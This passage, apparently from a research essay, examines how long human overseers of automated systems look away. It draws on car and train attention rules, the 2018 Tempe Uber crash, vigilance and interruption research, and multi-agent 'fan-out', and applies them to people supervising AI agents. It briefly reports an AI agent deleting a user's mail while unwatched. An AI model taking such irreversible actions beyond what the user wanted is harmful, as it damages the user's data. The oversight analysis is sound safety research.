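| UN Regulation 171, hands | Hands off the wheel | 5 seconds; 10 seconds if the driver is watching the road | Stronger warnings, then a safe stop |
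| UN Regulation 157 | Signs that the driver is available | 30 seconds; 1 second out of the seat | Warning, handover demand, then a safe stop |
| German train device | Regular release of a pedal | 30 seconds | Lamp, sound, then automatic braking |
| Ship's bridge alarm | Press of a reset button | 3 to 12 minutes | Alarms that reach more and more of the crew |

The clearest comparison is between Regulations 171 and 157, which both allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on similar roads. At that speed, Regulation 171 lets the driver look away for 3.5 seconds before a warning, while Regulation 157 has no such limit. Since the speed is the same, the difference must come from what the car can do without the driver.

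Trains fit this explanation too. An express train is faster than a car, yet its driver can go 30 seconds without any sign of activity. That is more than eight times the 3.5 seconds that Regulation 171 allows for a look away at 130 km/h. The rails steer the train, and signals keep other trains away. If the driver doesn't respond, braking is usually safe.

A ship has no such fallback, because the alarm only calls another person. The long interval is safe only if danger develops slowly, which depends on where the ship is. At 15 knots, a ship covers 5.6 kilometers in twelve minutes. In mid-ocean that may be harmless, but if there are rocks one nautical mile (1.85 kilometers) ahead, the ship will hit them in four minutes, so a twelve-minute interval is too long.

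Other limits fit less well. The EU warning gives drivers more time in towns, where things change faster and the car still does nothing to help. Above 50 km/h, a driver holding the wheel under Regulation 171 gets 1.5 seconds more than an unassisted driver looking into the lower cabin. The assistance and the eventual safe stop might justify the extra time, but if Mütze's account is right, the negotiators did not choose the number for that reason. NHTSA's twelve-second limit is unrelated to the traffic.

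The times in the table also mean different things. In the gaze rules, the clock runs only while the driver looks away. On a ship or a train it runs all the time, so the interval limits how long an absence can go unnoticed. An officer who presses the button every ten minutes can read a book in between without setting off the alarm.

### Passing the check without paying attention

A device that requires an action can detect only that someone or something has performed it. A German train driver may have to release the pedal 120 times an hour, always in the same way and usually when nothing unusual is happening on the line. Such a movement can easily become a reflex that people keep performing when they are drowsy or thinking about something else.

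Earlier versions on some trains only required the driver to hold down a pedal, on the assumption that a collapsed driver would release it. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, and the official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six passengers. Requiring a regular release solves that problem, and the ship standard similarly prevents an officer from extending the quiet period by jamming the reset button, but neither measure does much about the reflex.

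Some drivers defeat the check on purpose. Mütze reports that in some cars the system could register a weight attached to the steering wheel as the driver's hands. The amended Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to prevent misuse, such as a driver tapping the wheel in response to a request without taking hold of it.

Gaze checks are harder to fool, but a driver can satisfy them with a brief glance at the road. Under Regulation 171, a glance can count if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer must require longer where the situation calls for it. A driver could in principle look down for 4.9 seconds, up for 0.2 seconds, and down again, but manufacturers must have some strategy against repeated short looks away. The 2025 amendments add a firmer rule for drivers who have already had a warning. If they look back at the road and then, within two seconds, look away again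 for at least one second, the system must warn them again immediately.

Hands-off systems must also react when the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, since a fixed stare may mean the driver is no longer taking anything in. Of these rules, this one comes closest to detecting a driver who looks without seeing. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) points out that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. If a presence check for an AI agent only required the overseer to click a button, it would have the same weakness as the pedal.

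### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight contains no time limit. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and disregard or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

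Article 14 sets no limit on how long the overseer may look away or how quickly the system must stop. It requires a way to stop the system, but it doesn't require the system to detect that nobody is there to use it, or specify what the system should do if the overseer doesn't respond. Measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A single time limit would make little sense for a law that covers both software for screening job applicants and safety components in machinery. However, the vehicle rules also cover varied situations, and they specify what the machine must do when nobody responds.

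The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the date for a particular system depends on the amended text. Many agents will fall outside Article 14 regardless. An agent that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list, but one that only tidies its owner's inbox normally isn't, even if it can delete hundreds of emails before its owner reaches the computer.

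## Why people supervising automation look away longer and react later

Most of the glance research described so far studied people who were steering their own cars. Steering makes a driver look up every few seconds, because otherwise the car drifts out of its lane. When a machine steers, the driver only has to look up in case something goes wrong. The overseer of an AI agent is in a similar position. People who supervise automation tend to look away for longer, and some act too late even when they are looking.

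### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, published in 1948, in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double jump, and volunteers had to report each one. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little for the rest of the two-hour test.

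Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It sets in early, so short shifts only partly prevent it.

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, most overseers have other work within reach. Automation complacency is a drop in performance that occurs when a person monitors an automated system too little, typically because the system seldom fails. This is roughly the definition in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

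In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 82% of them when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well, so the other tasks seem to have drawn attention away from a system that appeared predictable.

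It can be reasonable to check a reliable machine less often. If a machine goes wrong once in a thousand actions, a person who checks them all will find nothing 999 times, and could have spent that time on something else. But people develop the habit of looking away because failures are rare, while the damage also depends on how severe a failure is and how fast it happens.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation and industrial control. With more automation, people did better at routine work but were less aware of what was going on and had more difficulty recovering when something failed. Researchers call this an irony of automation, because improving the automation makes people worse at taking over from it.

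### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with a driving system from Uber's self-driving division. The system did all the driving on mapped routes, but it was still under development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to step in. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

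Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB measured her glances from video recorded inside the car. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or almost eleven minutes, looking down toward where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

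| Time before impact | Uber's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognizes an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
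| About 1 second | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path.

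An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still on a curve, where even a careful driver might not have looked far enough across the road to see her. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 meters from Herzberg, with her in plain view under the streetlights. NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection, would have stopped the car in time. It rounds this to 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond.

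Those 2 to 4 seconds had to cover both the time away, T, and the re-orientation time, r. The operator's final glance lasted about five seconds, but if she needed 1.5 seconds (an assumed figure) to take in the scene and react, she could have looked away for only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after Herzberg came into view.

### What Uber had removed

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had removed several protections against such lapses.

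Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for the recording. Operators no longer had a colleague who could also watch the road and whose presence reminded them of their duties, and the tablet gave them an official reason to look away from the road occasionally.

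Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the operator, the car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when a British research center re-created the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

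Uber delayed the car's braking by one second so that false alarms would not cause violent, unnecessary stops. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded until it had passed, so she could do so only if she had already noticed the danger herself.

Uber had reason to expect distracted operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 of them breaking the ban on phones; nine got more training and nine lost their jobs. Yet supervisors rarely watched the cabin camera footage. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was safety.

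The work also encouraged complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The operators must have learned from most of those laps to expect that nothing would happen.

The other contributing factors the NTSB identified were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state set up a committee on self-driving vehicles in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

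### Glances when the car does the steering

Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars studied a less extreme case than watching television at the wheel. Their 106 participants, who worked for Volvo but not on automation, had no phone and knew that somebody was observing them. Each sat at the wheel for half an hour on a test track while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. Every driver looked away from the road for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 looked away for more than eight. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver gazed at the center of the steering wheel. These figures count closed eyes as looking away, and one driver fell asleep.

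In the second experiment, 16 other drivers received fuller instructions, and a message appeared on the dashboard whenever they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. If they kept looking away, the message became more urgent and the car slowed gently.

| Measure | No reminders | Reminders and fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Glances away longer than 2 seconds (median driver) | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| Glances away longer than 4 seconds (median driver) | 1.3% | 0.4% |
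| Drivers with a glance longer than 8 seconds | 11 of 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Average number of glances away per hour | 566 | 664 |
| Average share of time looking at the road ahead | 78.8% | 81.6% |

The total time drivers spent looking at the road hardly changed, but they mostly replaced long glances away from it with a larger number of short ones. This helps because crash risk rises steeply with the length of a single glance. The reminders and instructions changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with both, these drivers took somewhat more glances of over two seconds than people driving ordinary cars.

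### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle

The second and third experiments by Victor and colleagues ended with a test of whether drivers would intervene. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable model car in the lane. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to steer or brake within about three seconds.

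Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined video of 76 drivers to find at which stage the response to an obstacle had failed. Of these drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle although they were looking at it. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, and the obstacle had also been briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, at the top of a rise. A third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and almost half never began to steer.

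The researchers asked the drivers afterwards how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Twenty-one of the 46 who reported high trust had crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but drivers with low trust typically started steering 1.9 seconds before it, and those with high trust 1.1 seconds before it. So the high-trust drivers as a group noticed something unusual about as early as the others but waited longer to act.

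One driver who hit the bag had almost steered, but held back "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". The driver had mispredicted what the car would do, and looking harder at the bag would not have corrected that.

Explaining the system's limits helped little. In the second experiment, drivers read a two-page manual that made them responsible for safety, and 5 of 16 crashed. In the third, drivers were explicitly told in classroom training about a week beforehand that the car would not brake for certain obstacles, and 16 of 60 crashed. Half an hour of faultless driving apparently influenced drivers more than what they had been taught.

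Half the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without the requirement. These are too few crashes to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the results show no sign that holding the wheel made drivers steer earlier.

The crash rate would probably be lower on a real road, because a safety driver sat in the back seat, the obstacles were soft, and two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment had deliberately chosen not to intervene. The trust ratings also came after the event, so a crash may have influenced them. The drivers' behavior only partly resembles the inattentional blindness described earlier. The radiologists failed to notice the gorilla, but many of these drivers noticed the obstacle and expected the machine to deal with it.

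### Hands on the wheel come before understanding

Some automated cars let the driver stop supervising until the car asks for help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers respond, nearly all done in simulators. It defined take-over time as the time from the request, or from the event on the road that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

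Average reaction times vary widely between experiments. In one, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In another, which gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds to respond. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, found an overall average of about three seconds.

Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more time. According to the same review, drivers with three seconds before the automation reached its limit took over after 1.1 seconds on average, while those with seven seconds took over after 3.0 seconds. Take-over time therefore partly reflects how urgent the situation seemed and is a poor measure of how fast a person can respond.

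Across the 129 studies, drivers took over sooner in these conditions:

- the situation was more urgent
- they were not holding a device, such as a phone
- they were not doing something else that required looking
- they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment
- the request came as a sound or vibration, and not only as a visual message or not at all

Age had no consistent effect. In conditions where the average time was slower, times also varied more between drivers, so the slowest drivers took far longer than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress this point because the drivers who crash are the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how long drivers took, not how well they drove afterwards.

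That caveat matters because drivers can start moving before they understand what is wrong. In a take-over, the driver perceives the request, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet into position, and acts. A chime is enough to make someone grab the wheel, but choosing between braking and changing lanes requires knowing where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, which takes several looks. A driver who brakes hard without checking the mirror has a short take-over time but may get hit from behind.

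Drivers also control the car less well just after they take over. Normally a driver's eyes guide the hands from moment to moment, and automatic steering breaks that link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment in which people looked further ahead while the car steered, but drove less steadily around an obstacle after taking over.

For these reasons, the three-second average is too short to use as an estimate of r. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate, the same time a car under UN Regulation 157 normally waits before beginning its safe stop. Both figures include time to carry out the maneuver as well as to understand the scene. They also apply to a driver returning to the road, a familiar setting. An overseer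 returning to an agent's log may have to read what the agent has been doing before the latest action makes sense.

### What alerts and cameras can do

A hazard warning alerts people to a problem, and the take-over studies suggest that sound or vibration gets them to act sooner. But the machine can only give a warning if it has recognized the problem. Uber's system recognized the problem too late, and the Volvo on the test track never reacted to the garbage bag.

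An attention reminder can work even when the machine hasn't detected its own mistake, because it only has to detect that the person has stopped looking. The Volvo experiments suggest that reminders can nearly eliminate very long glances. After the Tempe crash, Uber added a similar reminder, using a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and left Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched on. The NTSB judged that the second person and the new camera only began to address the weaknesses in oversight, and it did not measure how much either reduced risk.

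Half an hour of gaze records can also reveal more than the final seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed on the test track had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding drive. Slow responses to reminders and an unusually fixed gaze were also associated with crashing. A monitoring system could use these patterns to identify a supervisor who is gradually disengaging, even if they are looking at the screen when something goes wrong.

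*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists overreliance, mistaken ideas about what a system can do, and confusion about which mode it is in as recurring problems in crashes involving partly automated cars. A driver can have any of these problems while looking straight ahead, and a camera cannot detect whether the driver expects the car to handle the situation.

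Requiring drivers to do something may help where getting them to look is not enough, though the evidence is mixed. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. These drivers were better at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane without warning. The same requirement made no detectable difference with the garbage bag and the model car. One plausible reason is that a driver holding the wheel can feel the steering go wrong, but feels no change when the car fails to detect an obstacle.

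## Switching between an agent and other work

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who broke a rule by watching television, someone who answers email while a coding agent runs usually breaks no rule, and freeing up that time may be why they use an agent. Psychologists call this task interleaving, which means doing part of one task, leaving it for another, and coming back later. The time away, T, ends when the person returns, and whatever they have forgotten or missed by then adds to the re-orientation time, r.

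### What people do while an agent runs

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about waiting for agents. The waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes, and people found them hard to predict. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

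Ten also said they often watched the agent. One had caught it looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. Mostly, though, they found the agent's log hard to follow and felt that watching wasted their time.

The researchers then recorded 16 users as they made short videos or small web tools with an agent. With the ordinary interface, half the waits lasted longer than 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. One reported shopping for a gift, and another answered questions from a manager. Participants were probably distracted for more than 35% of the time, because the software could not detect when someone looked at a phone with the agent's tab still open, as at least one participant did.

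The same participants also tried a side panel where they could ask about the running task and plan the next one. The share of time they spent in other tabs fell to 13%, but they spent much of the freed time chatting in the panel. This kept them closer to the agent's work, though they weren't necessarily watching what it did.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. By contrast, the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely watched in real time. Habits may have changed, but the findings are also compatible, since a person who glances at the log between emails can honestly report watching it.

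### When people leave a task and when they return

Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, gave people two sets of letters and asked them to make as many words as possible, switching between the sets whenever they liked. People switched often and spent more time on the set that yielded more words. Their "giving-up time", the time between finding their last word and deciding to switch, was longer for the less productive set, so they were not simply leaving after a fixed number of seconds without a word.

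This may help explain why overseers pay so little attention to agents. An overseer has nothing to do while reading a log in which nothing goes wrong, but can answer an email every minute or two. Someone who favors work with frequent results will spend most of their time on email.

The comparison is imperfect because each stretch of attention to a word game brings a small reward, while watching an agent is almost always uneventful but occasionally matters a great deal. When a laboratory task awards points for both activities, people learn within a few minutes to divide their time almost optimally. An overseer gets no such score, and nearly every time they look away, nothing goes wrong, just as nearly every lap was uneventful for Uber's operators.

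People also prefer to leave a task at natural break points, where one part is finished and the next has not begun. Janssen, Brumby and Garnett (2012), in *Natural Break Points*, had participants steer a simulated vehicle while dialing two phone numbers that contained sets of repeating digits. Participants tended to switch after typing a complete set, and sometimes between the chunks in which they had memorized the number. Switching at these points leaves little to hold in mind, whereas someone who stops partway through a set has to remember how many digits they have typed.

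The exact pattern depended on which task participants prioritized. People therefore tend to switch at break points but can switch at other times, and an overseer who takes the agent's risks seriously can presumably learn to stop mid-sentence.

Without that effort, the structure of the other task determines how long the agent goes unwatched. Suppose an overseer writes emails and checks the agent only between them. If every email takes 90 seconds, a problem that begins at a random moment goes unseen for 45 seconds on average. If half the emails take 20 seconds and half take 160, the average email still takes 90 seconds, but the average delay rises to 72 seconds, because eight out of nine random moments fall within a long email. The delay is the same whether the agent is formatting a document or emptying a database, because the overseer finishes the email before looking.

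### What fades while a person is away

A person who leaves a task halfway has to remember what they were about to do. According to *Interrupting Problem Solving*, older versions of ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thinking, assumed that people could recall a suspended goal instantly and without effort, however long they had been away.

Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed instead that goals fade like other memories. In their account, called memory for goals, each goal has a level of activation, which is roughly how easily it comes to mind. When a person stops using a goal, its activation declines and newer goals compete with it. Spending time fixing the goal in memory before leaving helps the person recover it, as does a cue in the surroundings on returning. Altmann and Trafton tested this account by simulating people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks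 between pegs and must often put off one move until they have made several others. The simulation reproduced people's behavior well.

The fading follows a power function, which is steep at first and then levels off. With an exponent of one half, the value such models usually use, the rule is:

Strength after t seconds = strength after 1 second ÷ √t

After four seconds, the memory of the goal is half as strong as it was after one second. After 16 seconds it is a quarter as strong, and after 64 seconds an eighth. Most of the loss therefore happens within the first minute, and staying away for eleven minutes instead of ten makes hardly any difference to memory.

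Researchers measure how disruptive an interruption is by the resumption lag, the time a person needs to get going again after returning to the interrupted task. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving simple Tower of London puzzles. People took longer to retrieve their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. An overseer who spends a minute on a difficult message should therefore need longer to recover than one who spends it on an easy message. Recovery is also gradual. In one laboratory task, people sped up over roughly their first ten responses after returning, which took about 15 seconds.

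These lags are only a lower bound on r for an overseer, because a puzzle stays as the player left it, while an agent may have taken thirty new actions. The log helps the overseer catch up on those actions, and a good summary would help more. Neither does much to remind the overseer of what they intended to do, such as "stop it before it touches the live database", unless they wrote that down.

### Interruptions of three or four seconds

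Even a very short interruption can make people lose their place in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students worked through seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. At step U, for example, they decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at step R whether it was red or yellow. After L they returned to U. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next.

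About every six steps, a short code replaced the task, and the student had to type it before continuing. The code had four characters for 200 students and two for the other 100.

| | Four characters | Two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Wrong step immediately after an interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step at other times | 1.8% | 2.0% |

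The longer interruption roughly tripled the rate of these errors and the shorter one doubled it. The rate was back to normal by the second step after an interruption. The students judged colors and letters as accurately as before, but sometimes at the wrong point in the sequence. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

The students barely slowed down after an interruption. Their first correct response took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.7 after the longer interruptions, and no longer than usual after the shorter ones. Many of the students who lost their place seem not to have realized it.

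The shorter interruption lasted about as long as one ordinary step of the task, so memory fading over time can't explain why errors doubled. Altmann and colleagues suggest that shifting attention is itself disruptive, because each step normally brings the next to mind and the interruption stops this from happening. If so, leaving a task does some harm immediately, in addition to the harm that grows with the length of the absence.

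The threefold increase in errors may not apply to an overseer who glances at a message for four seconds. The students still chose the right step about 94% of the time after the longer interruption, and the task was designed to give them little help in finding their place. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier experiments usually found that people resumed more slowly but made no more errors, possibly because richer displays let them work out where they were. An agent's log is a rich display, so overseers who read it when they return will probably be slow to resume more often than they lose their place.

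The UNRAVEL result applies better when the overseer has to remember their place in a sequence. Suppose a programmer checks four of nine changed files, glances at a message, and resumes at the sixth. They have skipped the fifth file, which is the same kind of error, and there may be nothing on the screen to show it.

### Neglect time and fan-out

An overseer who has spare time while one agent works can run a second agent. Robotics researchers studied the same situation in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to control several robots.

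Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They call this the neglect time. The interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot working properly again. Together these give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once:

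Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. Ten divided by two is five, and adding one gives six, the number of such agents one overseer can handle. The overseer spends the first two minutes on agent A, the next two on agent B, and so on through agent F. At minute twelve, agent A has been alone for ten minutes and needs attention again. The added one counts agent A itself. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the division gives only the number of *other* robots the person can attend to while the original one works alone.

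Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. The number is probably lower in practice, for several reasons.

Interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's goal and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. With more robots, the person has more to choose between and, if the robots' situations differ, more to recall. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance may keep falling while the returning person works out what state it is in, so the person has to come back before the neglect time is up. Likewise, an overseer who wants to prevent harm has to come back before r is up.

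Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving simulated robots alone and timing how long they made progress. These times were much longer than the times users left the robots alone in practice, because users intervened early when they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. Measuring the machine alone can therefore overstate how long people will leave it.

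Neglect time measures how long an agent stays productive. For safety, the biggest problem with this measure is that an agent can do irreversible harm long before its productivity drops. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves rapidly toward its target and into a dead end, so it appears effective while it is making things worse. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail was also performing well if judged by emails processed per minute.

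### When agents wait for the overseer

The simple formula assumes that agents need attention one after another, at convenient moments, and that the overseer always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, examined how the number of drones one person can control changes when these assumptions don't hold. A drone may have to queue while the operator deals with another, or wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realize that it needs help.

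If these delays add two minutes to each two-minute interaction in the example above, each interaction takes four minutes. Ten divided by four is 2.5, and adding one gives 3.5, so the overseer can manage three agents with a little time to spare, instead of six.

That is a drop of 42%, and Cummings and Mitchell found drops of a similar size. In their simulation, including the waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because of loss of awareness. They also tested a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptions, which should have removed most of the queueing. Awareness delays alone still cut the number by 36%.

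A two-minute wait only delays an AI agent held at an approval prompt, but an agent that is already doing something wrong may do more of it in that time.

### Running several agents in practice

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. Eight typically ran three at once. Most had started running several agents to fill the time spent waiting for a single one. A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) likewise now takes on two or three problems while waiting for AI to respond.

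An overseer with three agents can have little time for each. An agent might run for 76 seconds before it needs attention, the median wait that Pu and colleagues recorded. If all three do, the fan-out formula gives the overseer at most 38 seconds for each agent, including the time it takes to recall what the agent is for. That may be enough to answer a simple question, but it is hardly enough to check a change across several files.

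All 14 people described coordinating and monitoring the agents as a burden. One said they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", which is the kind of forgetting that memory-for-goals theory predicts. Others found that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they were absorbed in another session. Ten arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance but still missed updates when they turned away briefly.

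In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of the developers who responded found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying, though the correlation was modest and doesn't show which caused which.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans the work, shows what each agent is doing and flags those that need attention. Sixteen people, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on six small programming tasks with it and six without. With the dashboard, they used an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.3 without it, and completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2. Their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to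 6.2 on a seven-point scale.

However, their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, and their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Overseers can evidently know that an agent needs attention without knowing what has gone wrong or how to fix it. The participants also did not have to review the code, so the experiment could not show whether people miss more faults when they run more agents.

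The studies of agents described here record what people do, how tired they feel and how much they finish. None of them measured the resumption lag of a returning overseer, or counted the harmful actions an agent took while its overseer was busy with another agent. The best available evidence on both still comes from experiments with puzzles, letter sequences and simulated drones, none of which involved reading a long log.

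Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that no two agents would change the same files. One had found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one at a time. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who works on three to eight projects at once and saves the biggest tasks for times of distraction. When writing the quoted passage, this developer had agents reorganizing the code of four projects, and each job would take one to two hours. Matching long tasks to long absences avoids constant switching and is reasonable if the changes are easy to undo, but it also gives an agent that misunderstood its instructions an hour or more to act on the mistake.

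## How fast AI agents act and how long people leave them alone

How much an agent can do in an unwatched hour depends on how quickly it acts, which varies with the kind of tool it uses. An agent that uses text commands sends a short line and gets a short reply, while a computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, decides where to click, and waits for the result.

### Seconds per action

In mid-2025 computer-use agents were very slow. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed one on 37 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which they expect a person to do in under 30 seconds. Another task took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or roughly 50 seconds a step, so an overseer who looked away for a minute would have missed one or two steps. The language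 model accounted for most of the running time, as it planned each step and checked the result. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a growing record of its earlier actions.

By late 2026 the interval between an agent's actions was down to a few seconds. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds per OSWorld task on its low reasoning setting. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on its medium setting, averaged 268 seconds and 32.5 steps, or about eight seconds a step. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average delay of 6.5 seconds between seeing the screen and acting on it in OSWorld, and delays of 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones.

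People still act faster than AI agents. In the games used as tests in *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested somewhat older models on small interface tasks, and even the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person.

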